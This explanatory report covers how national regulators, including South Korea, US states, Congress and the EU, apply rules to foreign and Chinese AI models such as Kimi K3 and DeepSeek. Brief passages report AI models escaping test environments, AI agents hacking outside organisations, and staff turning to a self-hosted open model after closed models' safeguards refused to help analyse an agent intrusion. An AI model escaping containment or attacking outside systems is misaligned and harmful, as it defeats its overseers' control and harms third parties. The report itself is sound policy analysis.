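# Regulating AI models from many countries, including authoritarian states, under national standards

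## How do foreign AI models reach a country, and who makes them?

Regulating foreign AI models means applying one country's rules on safety, disclosure and data to models that firms in other countries have built. This resembles regulating imported cars or medicines, except that nothing has to pass through customs. A model is a computer file that people can use from another continent, or copy onto their own machines, without the developer opening an office in their country.

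Most regulators have to deal with foreign AI models because few countries have a leading developer of their own. Stanford's AI Index, which the National Law Review cites, lists 59 notable models from American organisations in 2025 and 35 from Chinese organisations. No other country had more than eight. For a regulator in Ottawa, Nairobi or Jakarta, nearly every notable model is foreign, and many come from firms that answer to the Chinese government.

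### Weights, and what it means to publish them

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, consists mostly of numbers called weights. During training, an algorithm adjusts billions or trillions of weights until the model can predict and generate text. The weights store most of what the model has learned. They can be saved in a file, and anyone with that file and enough hardware can run the model.

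A developer can keep that file on its own servers and offer the model to the public through an app or an application programming interface (API), which other programs use to send requests and get answers. A model that someone else runs for the user in this way is a hosted model. If the developer never releases the weights, the model is closed, and people can use it only through hosting. An open-weight model is one whose weights the developer posts for anyone to download, which allows other firms to host it too.

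In Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, the computer scientist James Landay distinguishes open-weight models from open-source ones. An open-weight release can disclose nothing about the model's training data and history, while an open-source release should also include enough code and information for outsiders to study how the developer made the model. Researchers still disagree about how much disclosure "open source" requires. A regulator therefore cannot learn how a model was made just by having its file.

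Once a model's weights are published, people make derivative models by training it further on their own data, merging it with another model, or compressing it to run on cheaper hardware. Hugging Face, which runs the main website for sharing models, counted 151,448 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models in an August 2026 report quoted by Constellation Research. It also found that roughly 180 to 210 new ones were arriving each day.

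Developers can also build on someone else's model through distillation, which means collecting that model's answers and training another model on them. This requires no access to the weights, so closed models can be distilled too. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has accused the Chinese firm Moonshot AI of distilling a model made by the American firm Anthropic, according to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*.

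Developers also add safeguards, meaning training and filters that make a model refuse harmful requests. Some safeguards are built into the model's weights. Others are separate programs that screen the model's inputs and outputs, and these work only if whoever runs the model turns them on.

### Four routes for one model

Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, introduced its Kimi K3 model in mid-July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters (roughly, another word for weights). It is a good example because people can access it by every existing route.

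The simplest route is Moonshot's own service. A user opens the Kimi app, or a firm connects its software to Moonshot's API, and Moonshot's computers run the model. Under Moonshot AI's *Terms of Service* (2026), the user contracts with a company in Singapore. That company may suspend an account without notice or discontinue the service, and it caps its liability at the past year's fees or 100 US dollars, whichever is greater. The data appears to go to China. Under the *Kimi Privacy Policy* (2026), in force since August, a different company, Beijing Moonshot Technology, is responsible for personal information and promises to store it there. On a help page, *Data Usage and Sharing*, Moonshot also gives China as the storage location and says it may train its models on de-identified conversations unless the user opts out.

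It is unclear whether the August policy applies to a user in, say, Germany who signed up with the Singapore company. The policy covers everything on kimi.com, but any separate policy for a particular product overrides it. Like Moonshot, Z.ai is split between companies. It is a Chinese developer, but its *Privacy Policy* names a Singapore company as the controller of users' data. A regulator with a complaint must first work out which company to contact.

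The second route is through another company's cloud. Databricks, an American data company, hosts K3 on servers in the United States, so prompts don't need to reach Moonshot. Databricks promises customers that their data stays within its own security perimeter under a zero-retention arrangement. It can also cut off a customer immediately if it suspects a breach of its terms for Kimi models. A customer in a third country who uses this service is therefore using a Chinese model that an American company controls.

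Hosting can involve more companies than the customer notices. Microsoft sells K3 through its Foundry platform. TechNode's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 reaches enterprise users through Fireworks on Microsoft Foundry* (2026) explains that Microsoft handles billing and identity while a smaller firm, Fireworks AI, does the computing. On the catalogue page, *FW-Kimi-K3*, Microsoft warns buyers that their data leaves its systems and that its usual commitments about where data resides do not apply.

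Moonshot lets other companies sell its best model partly because it could not serve everyone itself. Within days of the launch, demand exceeded its computing capacity and it stopped taking new subscribers. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Scientific American that publishing the weights allows other companies to distribute the model through their data centres, while Moonshot still sells its own subscriptions and API.

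Moonshot kept some legal control over the largest hosts. Willison (2026) reports in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that the K3 licence requires a separate agreement with Moonshot from any firm that sells models as a service and whose corporate group takes in more than 20 million dollars over 12 months. Moonshot could presumably end such an agreement, and the host would then have to stop offering the model or break its contract, but Moonshot could not delete the model from the host's servers. Most Chinese developers do not keep even this much control. According to the Manhattan Institute, 81% of Chinese models above 20 billion parameters are released under the Apache 2.0 or MIT licences, which allow commercial use with very few conditions, compared with 29% of American models of that size.

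A user can also skip the hosts and download K3. The 1.56-terabyte file fits on an ordinary external hard drive, but the model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, lists a Dell server with Nvidia's B300 chips as compatible hardware for running it. Companies, universities and ministries can therefore run K3 more easily than private individuals can. Smaller models run on a laptop. When users run a downloaded model themselves, prompts and answers stay on their machines, and nobody outside can switch the model off. Landay's worry that such a model might "phone home" with data applies mainly to the software around it, since a file of numbers cannot open a network connection by itself, though an agent with internet access can.

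In July 2026, Hugging Face staff were investigating an intrusion by AI agents when the safeguards on leading closed models blocked their requests for help in analysing the attack. They completed the analysis with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model by Z.ai, which they ran on their own servers.

Finally, K3 can arrive inside another firm's product. Databricks invites its customers to build K3-powered agents (programs that carry out tasks in several steps), and the people who use such an agent may never see the name Kimi. A firm can also train the weights further first, as the American software maker Cursor did with K3's predecessor, Kimi K2.5. Cursor said that about a quarter of the computing that went into the finished model came from the Chinese base, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026). The product maker still has to get the model by one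 of the other routes, and if it uses Moonshot's API, its users' data goes to Moonshot.

| How K3 arrives | Who handles the user's data | Who can switch it off |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot's own app or API | Moonshot; for the app, apparently on servers in China | Moonshot |
| A cloud company that hosts the weights | The host, and sometimes a second firm that does the computing | The host; Moonshot only through its licence |
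| A download | The user | The user |
| A component of another product | The product's maker, plus whoever runs the model for it | The product's maker, or whoever runs the model for it |

### The market in late 2026

American firms, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, make the leading closed models. The leading open-weight models come from Chinese firms: Alibaba (Qwen), DeepSeek, Moonshot (Kimi), Z.ai (GLM) and MiniMax. These models trail the best closed ones by some months. American cloud providers routinely offer them, and Amazon added models from all five firms to its Bedrock service in a single announcement (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock adds support for six fully-managed open weights models*, 2026). OpenAI and Google also publish the weights of some less capable models, and Meta and Nvidia have released new open models this year.

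Suppliers elsewhere are fewer and often less independent than they look. According to the National Law Review, France's Mistral is the only developer outside the United States and China that observers regularly describe as near the frontier. South Korea named five national champions in 2025, including LG AI Research and SK Telecom, and three Korean models were trending at once on Hugging Face in February 2026 (Hugging Face, 2026). Korea reportedly dropped another of the five, Naver, for relying on pre-trained components that were not its own. Other governments have been less strict. Singapore's flagship model, SEA-LION, and the United Arab Emirates' K2 Think both use Qwen as their base. Rakuten AI 3.0, which the Japanese government helped fund, turned out to be a derivative of DeepSeek V3, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*.

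Estimates of how widely people use Chinese models depend on what is counted. Hugging Face reported that Chinese models made up 41% of downloads on its site in the year to February 2026, and American models 36.5%. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) found a larger Chinese lead on the same site. It tracked about 1,500 mainstream language models from November 2023 to March 2026 and counted 1.15 billion downloads for Chinese developers, 723 million for American and 163 million for European ones, which puts China at about 56% of the total for the three regions. The two shares differ at least partly because they cover different models. Hugging Face counts every kind of model, including the many that individuals upload, while the report leaves out small specialised tools and sorts developers by headquarters. In the report's data, China also accounted for 70% of new derivatives in February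 2026.

*Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026) reports Alibaba's claim in August 2026 that its models had been downloaded more than 3 billion times within six months, compared with 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta in Hugging Face's figures for the year. Alibaba's figure is probably not comparable with the other counts. Lambert and Brand recorded 154 million Qwen downloads in February, which at a constant rate would be less than a billion in six months, so Alibaba must have used a wider count or downloads must have grown very fast.

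Downloads measure interest in a file rather than use of the model. The most quoted source on use is OpenRouter, which passes developers' requests on to many models and publishes how many tokens (fragments of words) each one processes. In the week to 22 November 2026 it handled 210 trillion tokens, up from about 7 trillion in a comparable week a year earlier. Six of the nine busiest models were Chinese and processed 111 trillion tokens, while the three American ones processed 19 trillion, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). Chinese models therefore had at least 53% of the traffic. Roughly another 38% went to models outside the top nine, which the country totals seem to omit.

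Both sources have serious limitations. OpenRouter's data exclude use through model developers' own apps and APIs, the big clouds, and private machines, and its customers are software developers looking for a good price. One cheap DeepSeek model accounted for 65 trillion tokens that week. Yicai Global notes that foreign rivals remain highly competitive in high-value paid work. On Hugging Face, automated systems inflate the totals by repeatedly downloading small models. Six small Qwen models drew 32.9 million downloads in February 2026, about as many as six other developers combined. Downloads are less lopsided among large models, and Lambert and Brand found that OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS 120B was doing far better than usual for a model of its size.

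Download counts can also understate use, and for a regulator this matters more than overstating it. A bank that downloads a model once and runs it for a million customers counts as one download, and a cloud company that keeps its own copy may add almost nothing to the count. The published figures are good evidence that Chinese open-weight models are widely used and that their share rose steeply after early 2025, but a government cannot use them to work out how many of its hospitals or ministries depend on one.

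### What makes a model the product of an authoritarian state?

The phrase "released by an authoritarian state" can mean that a state body built the model, that the state paid for it, or that a private firm built it and the law and officials of its home state could compel the firm to follow orders. These situations are quite different, but people tend to conflate them in political debate.

Companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, rather than the state, built most of the Chinese models in the figures above. The state does provide support, though how much is hard to establish. The Manhattan Institute attributes China's lead in open-weight models partly to subsidies and other policy interventions. The government also has an interest in the models' spread. In a speech in Shanghai the day after K3's launch, Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source, The Wire China reported, and the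 U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) argues that open models and Chinese manufacturing strengthen each other. But state funding is a poor test of authoritarian control, because Rakuten's model would also meet it and Japan is a democracy.

Compulsion fits the Chinese case better. Chinese law obliges firms to cooperate with state intelligence work. Moonshot must also file its models and algorithms under Chinese rules, and posts the details in a *Public Notice of Algorithm and Model Filing Information for Kimi* (2026). How much this power matters abroad depends on how the model reaches users. Chinese officials could order Moonshot to hand over conversations from its app or to close the service to some country. They have no such control over a copy of K3 already running in Texas. They could exert influence there only through what went into the weights before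 release, or through the decision whether to publish a successor.

The Emirati and Russian cases are hard to fit into the category. K2 Think comes from a university that Abu Dhabi's government founded, so it is closer to state-built than anything from Moonshot. But it is based on a Chinese company's model, and the Emirates are a close technology partner of the United States. In Russia, Sberbank, which the state controls through a majority stake, makes the GigaChat models, while Yandex, a private company, makes YandexGPT. Few people would expect private ownership to protect Yandex from a Kremlin order. Lambert and Brand's list by region includes no developers from either country, and their models matter here more for testing the category's definition than for their market share.

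Democracies also compel their developers. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used an unpublished letter to make Anthropic suspend foreign access to its two newest models. But earlier that year, a federal court had blocked parts of a different government action against the company. The chance that a court will block the government separates democracies from authoritarian states, though only by degree. A workable definition is that a model comes from an authoritarian state when its developer's home state can compel the developer and no independent court, legislature or press has a realistic chance of stopping or exposing the order. China, Russia and the Emirates all fit this definition, under which ownership and funding are evidence of how easily the state can compel the developer.

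### Rules about models and rules about origin

A government worried about foreign models can write two kinds of rule. An origin-neutral standard applies the same requirements to models from every country. For example, it might require testing of any model that gives medical advice before a hospital may use it. An origin-based restriction, such as a ban on Chinese models in government offices, applies because of the developer's country or ownership, regardless of the model's own properties.

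A rule can be origin-based without naming a country. A rule against "models whose developers a foreign government can secretly compel" is origin-based because it applies based on the developer's home state. A neutral rule can also affect one country far more than another. A duty to document the training data of every open-weight release would currently fall mostly on Chinese firms, because they publish the most popular open-weight models.

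Rules based on origin have to define where a model comes from, which is difficult when one model is built on another. SEA-LION's developer is headquartered in Singapore, but its base model is Chinese. Cursor's model is American, though a quarter of the computing behind it came from Beijing. Legislators have to decide whether a Chinese model still counts as Chinese after further training and, if not, how much training changes its status. Standards that apply regardless of origin avoid this problem, but they usually depend on evidence that only the developer holds, and a developer with no office, staff or assets in the country may see little reason to provide it.

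## What can a national regulator demand of a developer in another country?

In principle, a regulator can demand almost anything of a foreign developer that it can demand of a domestic one, but it may struggle to enforce those demands if the developer refuses. International lawyers separate a state's power to make rules (prescriptive jurisdiction) from its power to enforce them (enforcement jurisdiction). In the *Lotus* case of 1927, the Permanent Court of International Justice held that states have wide freedom to legislate about events outside their borders, but may not exercise power on another state's territory without permission. Italy can therefore make a law about how a firm in Hangzhou handles Italians' data, although modern practice expects some real connection between the country and the conduct. Italian inspectors cannot enter the firm's office without China's permission. If Italy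 fines the firm, a Chinese court is very unlikely to collect the money, since courts in most countries decline to enforce another state's penalties.

Regulators can also struggle to enforce their decisions against foreign firms from democracies. In 2024 the Dutch data-protection authority fined Clearview AI, an American facial-recognition company, 30.5 million euros. Clearview replied that it had no place of business in the EU and called the decision unenforceable.

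A Chinese developer may also need its government's permission to give a foreign regulator material such as training records. Article 36 of China's Data Security Law of 2021 forbids organisations in China to give data stored there to foreign judicial or law-enforcement bodies without official approval.

The regulator's leverage comes from whatever the developer has or wants inside the country, such as a subsidiary, paying customers or a place in the app stores. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes allowing any model, Chinese or not, into the American market only after it passes tests for cybersecurity, bioweapons and loss-of-control risks. This would probably work best on firms that sell access to hosted models, since a developer that only posts weights has less to lose.

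### Legal hooks

A law that applies abroad needs some fact that connects the foreign developer to the country. The most familiar is offering a product on the country's market. According to Slaughter and May's *The EU AI Act*, the EU's act covers providers anywhere in the world who place an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market. Foreign toy makers have long had to meet domestic standards on the same basis. Legislators can also require a weaker connection than a sale. An American bill that never passed, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, would have covered certain large models if they were "accessible to users in the United States", a condition that nearly anything posted on the internet meets.

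A regulator can also claim jurisdiction over foreign conduct because it affects residents. American courts developed this basis in competition cases from the 1940s, when they applied US law to foreign cartels that raised prices in the United States. Article 4 of South Korea's AI Basic Act likewise extends the act to conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or Korean users.

The EU's AI Act also applies to foreign providers of AI systems when people use the system's output in the EU. The drafters wanted to stop companies from sending European data abroad for processing and bringing back only the results. Slaughter and May point out that the wording covers much more than this, and that one AI-generated picture made in India and shared on social media in Europe could make the system's provider subject to the act. The European Commission has since written that incidental or unforeseeable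 use should not be enough by itself to trigger the act, but providers still don't know how to prove that a use was unforeseeable.

A law can require a foreign developer to appoint an authorised representative, a person or firm inside the country who answers to the regulator. In the EU, the representative has duties beyond forwarding letters and takes on some liability. Having a representative gives officials someone to question and a place to deliver an order. But this requirement is itself a demand on a foreign company, so it works mainly on companies that already intend to comply.

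### What twenty jurisdictions have enacted

The best evidence on how countries without a leading developer write their rules comes from *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026). It covers the EU and 19 states and territories, including Australia, Brazil, Kenya and Taiwan. Five researchers searched official gazettes, statute databases and regulators' guidance up to 30 July 2026, using the same search terms for every jurisdiction, and outside experts checked each result. The team recorded every provision in four areas: assessing systemic risk, evaluating models, prohibiting uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. They also recorded when they had confirmed that a jurisdiction had no rule, to distinguish it from one nobody had examined.

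They found 101 relevant instruments, of which only 42 define general-purpose AI or something like it. Seventeen of the twenty jurisdictions have at least one definition. The team sorted definitions by how they bring a model into scope:

- the model matches a written description
- it crosses a numerical threshold of capability or size
- someone uses it in a particular setting
- an authority designates it
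- it produces a particular kind of content, such as synthetic images

Fifteen of the seventeen jurisdictions define the models they cover by a written description, a kind of content, or both. Only the EU and South Korea add a threshold and a power to designate, and South Korea also considers the setting. A foreign open-weight model can easily match a written description, so most of these definitions could include Kimi K3 without any calculation.

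However, the definitions seldom have consequences for the developer. Only 22% of all the provisions are in binding law, and 15 of the 20 binding instruments do not define the class of models. Of the 136 provisions on evaluation, 6 are binding, and only 2 of those apply to the model's developer, one in the EU and one in South Korea. The paper's abstract counts only the EU provision, so the Korean entry is doubtful. Most of the binding rules elsewhere apply to courts, online services or other bodies that the state already supervised. Of the eleven jurisdictions that have a body to evaluate models, only the EU gave it power to act on its findings.

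Schwab and colleagues built their categories partly from EU law, which favours the EU in any comparison, and they relied on AI-assisted translation for the Korean texts. A long guidance document with many weak provisions can also inflate their counts. Still, the gap between 136 provisions and two binding duties on developers is too large for coding choices to explain.

One argument is that a small market is more likely to get extra documentation from a developer than a different model, because the developer can write documentation for one country while leaving the model identical everywhere. Safety measures built into the model are harder to vary by country, so a developer will either adopt them everywhere or resist the demand.

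### South Korea's local agent

South Korea's act, in force since 22 January 2026, is the most developed attempt outside the EU to bind foreign developers. Its decree applies the strictest safety duties to models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations that also meet criteria on how advanced and risky they are. Their developers must identify and reduce risks throughout each model's life and report the results to the science ministry.

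A company without a Korean address must also appoint a local agent if it meets any one of the decree's size tests: worldwide revenue of 1 trillion won (roughly 700 million dollars) in the previous year, 10 billion won in sales of AI services, or a daily average of a million users in Korea. If the agent breaks the act, the foreign company is responsible.

Korean law probably covers, in principle, a foreign developer that only publishes weights, because its conduct affects Korean firms and users. But the developer may not need to appoint an agent. Downloads don't count as sales or as daily users of its service, so a start-up could supply much of the Korean market through other companies' servers and stay below every threshold. A corporation of Alibaba's size would exceed the revenue threshold however little it earned in Korea. The maximum fine for failing to appoint an agent is 30 million won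 (about 20,000 dollars), and the government has promised a grace period of at least a year before it fines anyone.

### American states and Congress

| Rule | Position in December 2026 | Models covered | A foreign developer that only publishes weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | In force; fines deferred | At least 10²⁶ operations, plus other criteria, for the main safety duties | Probably covered; often needs no agent |
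| California, SB 53 | In force | Above 10²⁶ | Covered by the wording; a court's power is uncertain |
| New York, RAISE Act | Takes effect January 2027 | Above 10²⁶ | Arguably covered if New Yorkers can download the model |
| US Executive Order 14409 | In force; voluntary | Set by a classified cyber benchmark | Free to take part; no duty |
| US FRONTIER Act | Bill | Above 10²⁶ | Covered by the wording |
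| American AI Security Act | Bill | Left to regulations | Unclear |

Other American drafters have followed California's definitions, which Counsel Stack reproduces. A frontier model is a foundation model (one trained on broad data for many tasks) trained using more than 10²⁶ operations, including the developer's later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Developers of frontier models must publish a report when they release one and tell the state about serious incidents. Those with annual group revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

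California's SB 53 has no exemption for foreign companies or open weights, and it counts making a model available for copying as deployment. But a California court can hear a case against a foreign company only if the company has sufficient contact with the state, usually because it deliberately did business there. Courts have not settled whether posting a file on a website used worldwide is enough. New York's RAISE Act, which lawmakers amended to resemble SB 53, has the same problem. It applies to frontier models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York.

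The US federal government has chosen a voluntary arrangement. President Trump's order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), directed agencies to design a framework under which developers may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, using a classified test of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. The order rules out any compulsory licence. Officials finished the framework in August, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the White House had not released it. It was still unpublished in mid-October, and *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Conner, 2026) noted that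 nobody outside could tell which models it covered.

The order's text does not limit it to American developers. But a Chinese firm would be very unlikely to volunteer to show the NSA an unreleased model, and Beijing would probably object if it did. The agency can download open weights on the day they are released, but so can everyone else, and the 30 days are meant for finding and repairing weaknesses before then. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues for extending the review to such models, and cites researchers' reports that Kimi K3 escaped its test environment, as several closed models had.

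The main proposal for binding rules before the US Congress is the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), drafted jointly by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. It would cover any entity "operating in interstate or foreign commerce" that has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. The bill's definition of "deploy" includes making a model available for others to copy, and the bill lists releasing weights as an example of a change that can require a new risk assessment. A foreign developer that only publishes weights would therefore have to publish a safety report and disclose critical incidents within 72 hours, or face penalties of up to $1 million a day per violation.

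The bill's heavier duties would apply only to a developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. Such a developer would have to register, publish a risk framework and pay for an annual audit. Registration includes naming a contact person and, for a private company, the owners of 5% or more. Alibaba is more certain to meet these thresholds than a start-up such as Moonshot. The bill requires no representative in the United States, so the contact could be in Beijing. According to Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the commerce secretary could also suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. If the model's weights were already published, the order could only stop the developer from distributing more copies.

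The bill has not reached a vote. In September, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November. Democrats then won both chambers in the midterm elections. Trahan is now rewriting the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Her version would override only less strict state laws, whereas the July text would replace the frontier-safety rules of California, New York and Illinois.

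The American AI Security Act, which Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, would make the NSA's review compulsory. MeriTalk reports that developers would have to give the agency access to their models before release, along with information on training and safety tests. The agency would have 30 days to review a model, or 60 with an extension, and the developer could go ahead if the government missed the deadline. Otherwise, the developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before deploying. The Commerce Department would write the detailed rules for covered models, so it is not yet clear how they would treat foreign developers. If the rules covered a Chinese firm, it would have to give an American intelligence agency access to its unreleased model.

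### How compute thresholds work

Most of these laws use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that went into training a model, as a substitute for danger. Legislators like it because developers can estimate it before training starts, and because for years more compute reliably produced more capable models. A common approximation is:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

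The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. About two, a multiplication and an addition, produce a prediction, and about four more determine how to adjust the parameter afterwards. The word "active" matters because many recent models are divided into sections called experts and use only a few of them for any one token, leaving most of their parameters unused.

DeepSeek-V3, the Chinese model on which Japan's Rakuten AI 3.0 is based, is a good test because DeepSeek published both numbers. The model has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

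6 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.48 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

That is about a third of 10²⁵, the level at which EU law presumes systemic risk, and a thirtieth of the 10²⁶ in the Korean and American rules, even though the model was one of the most influential open-weight models of its time.

A regulator can check such a figure roughly against the hardware. DeepSeek reported 2.66 million hours of chip time for this training run. Dividing the operations by the time gives about 340 trillion operations per second for each chip. That is around a third of the chip's rated speed at 16-bit precision, which is plausible for a large run. But this check also relies on DeepSeek's own numbers, and a developer that wanted to stay out of scope could stop publishing such numbers.

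Newer models are larger, but they may still fall below the American threshold. Moonshot's Kimi K2 used 32 billion of its roughly 1 trillion parameters at a time, or about 3%. Suppose a model with K3's 2.8 trillion parameters used the same share, about 86 billion, and was trained on 30 trillion tokens. Training would take about 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations, which is over the European threshold but less than a sixth of the American one. To reach the American threshold of 10²⁶ with the same data, the model would need about 560 billion active parameters. The active share and amount of data are assumptions for illustration, and long reinforcement learning after the main run could add substantially to the total.

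American models can also fall below a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations. Anthropic stated in December 2026 that most of the Claude models it released that year took fewer operations than that to train. If that is right, such a threshold misses many of the models that legislators meant to cover.

More efficient training affects the laws unevenly. A company that has trained even one model above the threshold counts as a frontier developer under the FRONTIER Act, but it has to publish a safety report only when it deploys a frontier model. Its more efficient models would be exempt from that duty. A company with no model above the threshold would not be covered at all, and most Chinese developers may be in this position. The bill's drafters expected the threshold to become outdated and let officials raise it, but not lower it. Officials will probably need to lower it as training becomes more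 efficient.

Lowering the compute threshold can bring in more models than officials can supervise. The law firm Slaughter and May expects the EU's threshold to do this while still missing some dangerous models. A student model can gain much of a teacher model's ability through distillation with far less compute, and the EU's guidelines do not count the teacher's compute towards the student's total. The Commission has called compute an imperfect proxy and can designate a model on other grounds. The American order avoids this problem by testing capability directly, but because the test is secret, a developer cannot tell in advance whether the order will cover its model.

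### Three authorities against DeepSeek's app

Data-protection authorities have tested their reach over a Chinese developer more thoroughly than AI regulators have. When DeepSeek's chat app became popular around the world in January 2025, EU authorities could already use the General Data Protection Regulation, which applies to companies anywhere that offer services to people in the EU. Because DeepSeek had no establishment in the EU, it had no lead authority, and each authority could act alone.

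On 28 January, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, asked DeepSeek's companies in Hangzhou and Beijing what personal data they collected, where they got it, their legal basis for using it and whether they stored it in China. It gave them 20 days to answer. By the next day the app had disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores, though it was unclear whether DeepSeek or the stores had removed it. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On 30 January the Garante ordered it to stop processing Italian users' data immediately and opened an investigation. People who already had the app could generally keep using it. The order appears to still be in force, with no final decision.

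DeepSeek was more cooperative with Italy's competition authority, which opened a separate case in June 2025 because the chatbot did not warn users clearly enough that it could invent facts. DeepSeek offered to improve its warnings, and the authority accepted binding commitments and closed the case around the turn of the year. Changing a warning is much cheaper than changing where a company stores its data, which may explain the difference.

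South Korea's regulator got the most from DeepSeek. The Personal Information Protection Commission sent the company questions at the end of January 2025. DeepSeek appointed a local agent, admitted that it had paid too little attention to Korean privacy law, and accepted the commission's advice to suspend new downloads from 15 February. Existing users kept their access. In April the commission reported that DeepSeek had sent personal data to companies in China and the United States without users' consent. It had also sent users' prompts to Volcano Engine, an affiliate of TikTok's owner, ByteDance. The commission told DeepSeek to destroy the transferred prompts and correct its policies. DeepSeek had already stopped sending prompts to Volcano Engine on 10 April. The app returned to the stores on 28 April with a revised privacy policy, and DeepSeek was not fined.

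South Korea had no more power in Hangzhou than Italy did. DeepSeek seems to have cooperated because it wanted to stay in the Korean market, and the commission offered it a way back into the app stores.

On 6 May 2025, Berlin's data-protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, told DeepSeek to bring its transfers of German users' data to China into line with EU law, end them, or withdraw its app from German stores. DeepSeek did none of these, so on 27 June she reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Unlike a removal order, such a report only requires the platform to examine it promptly and make its own decision. Neither company appears to have removed the app, and the dispute over the transfers seems unresolved.

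All three authorities were dealing with a service that DeepSeek ran, so DeepSeek collected the data and could change its practices. None of their measures applied to DeepSeek's model weights, which an Italian company could still lawfully download on the day the Garante issued its order.

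## How does the European Union apply its rules to models made elsewhere?

The European measures against DeepSeek concerned its app and the personal data the app collected. The EU's AI Act also covers the model itself, including weights that a developer gives away. Its rules for general-purpose AI models (models that can do many different tasks) took effect in August 2025, and on 2 August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to enforce them.

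National authorities enforce most of the Act's rules for AI systems, which are finished products such as recruitment tools. The Commission alone enforces the rules for general-purpose models, through its AI Office (Marcelin 2026, *Enforcement of the AI Act*). A developer in Beijing therefore answers to one regulator for its model, whereas DeepSeek's app faced a different data-protection authority in each country.

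### When a foreign model is on the EU market

The duties fall on a model's "provider", usually its developer, once it places the model on the EU market by first supplying it for distribution or use there in the course of a commercial activity, even if for free. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a developer can do this by offering an API, releasing an app or uploading weights to a public repository. Moonshot therefore placed Kimi K3 on the EU market no later than the day it posted the weights. The guidelines do not bind the courts, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27*.

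Under the guidelines, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. DeepSeek-V3's training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, about 33 times that threshold.

A foreign model can also enter the EU inside someone else's product. Suppose a Chinese developer supplies a model to a firm in Singapore, which builds it into software that it sells in France. The Chinese developer is still the model's provider, unless it has clearly excluded the EU from the model's distribution and use. If it has, the Singapore firm becomes the provider. A developer can therefore use a licence clause to pass its European duties to other companies without making the model any harder to download. Meta withheld some of its Llama 4 models from the EU, but Cerqueira Da Costa (2026) points out in *Free, Open,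 and Untouchable?* that Europeans could get them from another site.

The Commission's authority is much less certain before a model is released. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the EU is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that hacked outside organisations. It is unclear whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a test environment, since the developer may not yet have placed it on any market.

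### What providers owe

| Duty | Ordinary model | Ordinary model under a free and open licence | Systemic-risk model, open or closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the AI Office | Yes | No | Yes |
| Documentation for firms that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Representative in the EU, for foreign developers | Yes | No | Yes |
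| Risk assessment, incident reports and security | No | No | Yes |

Article 53 contains the first four duties. The developer must document how it trained and tested the model, including the compute and energy used, and hand over this documentation on request. Firms that build products on the model get a shorter version covering its abilities and limits. The developer's copyright policy must explain how it respects website owners' opt-outs from data mining. The Act's preamble applies this duty wherever the training took place, although lawyers disagree about how far EU copyright law can govern copying done in China.

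The training-data summary is the only one of these documents that the Act requires developers to publish in full, and it must follow the AI Office's template. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, developers of models released before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to publish it. The developers of many older Chinese models, including the original DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, therefore do not yet have to publish one.

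Under Article 54 of the AI Act, a developer outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative in the EU before placing a model on the market there. The representative checks that the developer has written the documentation, keeps a copy for ten years and answers the AI Office's questions. A representative who believes the developer is breaking the Act must resign and tell the AI Office why.

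The heaviest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", roughly those capable enough to cause serious harm across the EU. Under Article 55, developers must test these models, including by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour, and assess and reduce the risks they find. Developers must also report serious incidents without undue delay and protect their models against theft and tampering.

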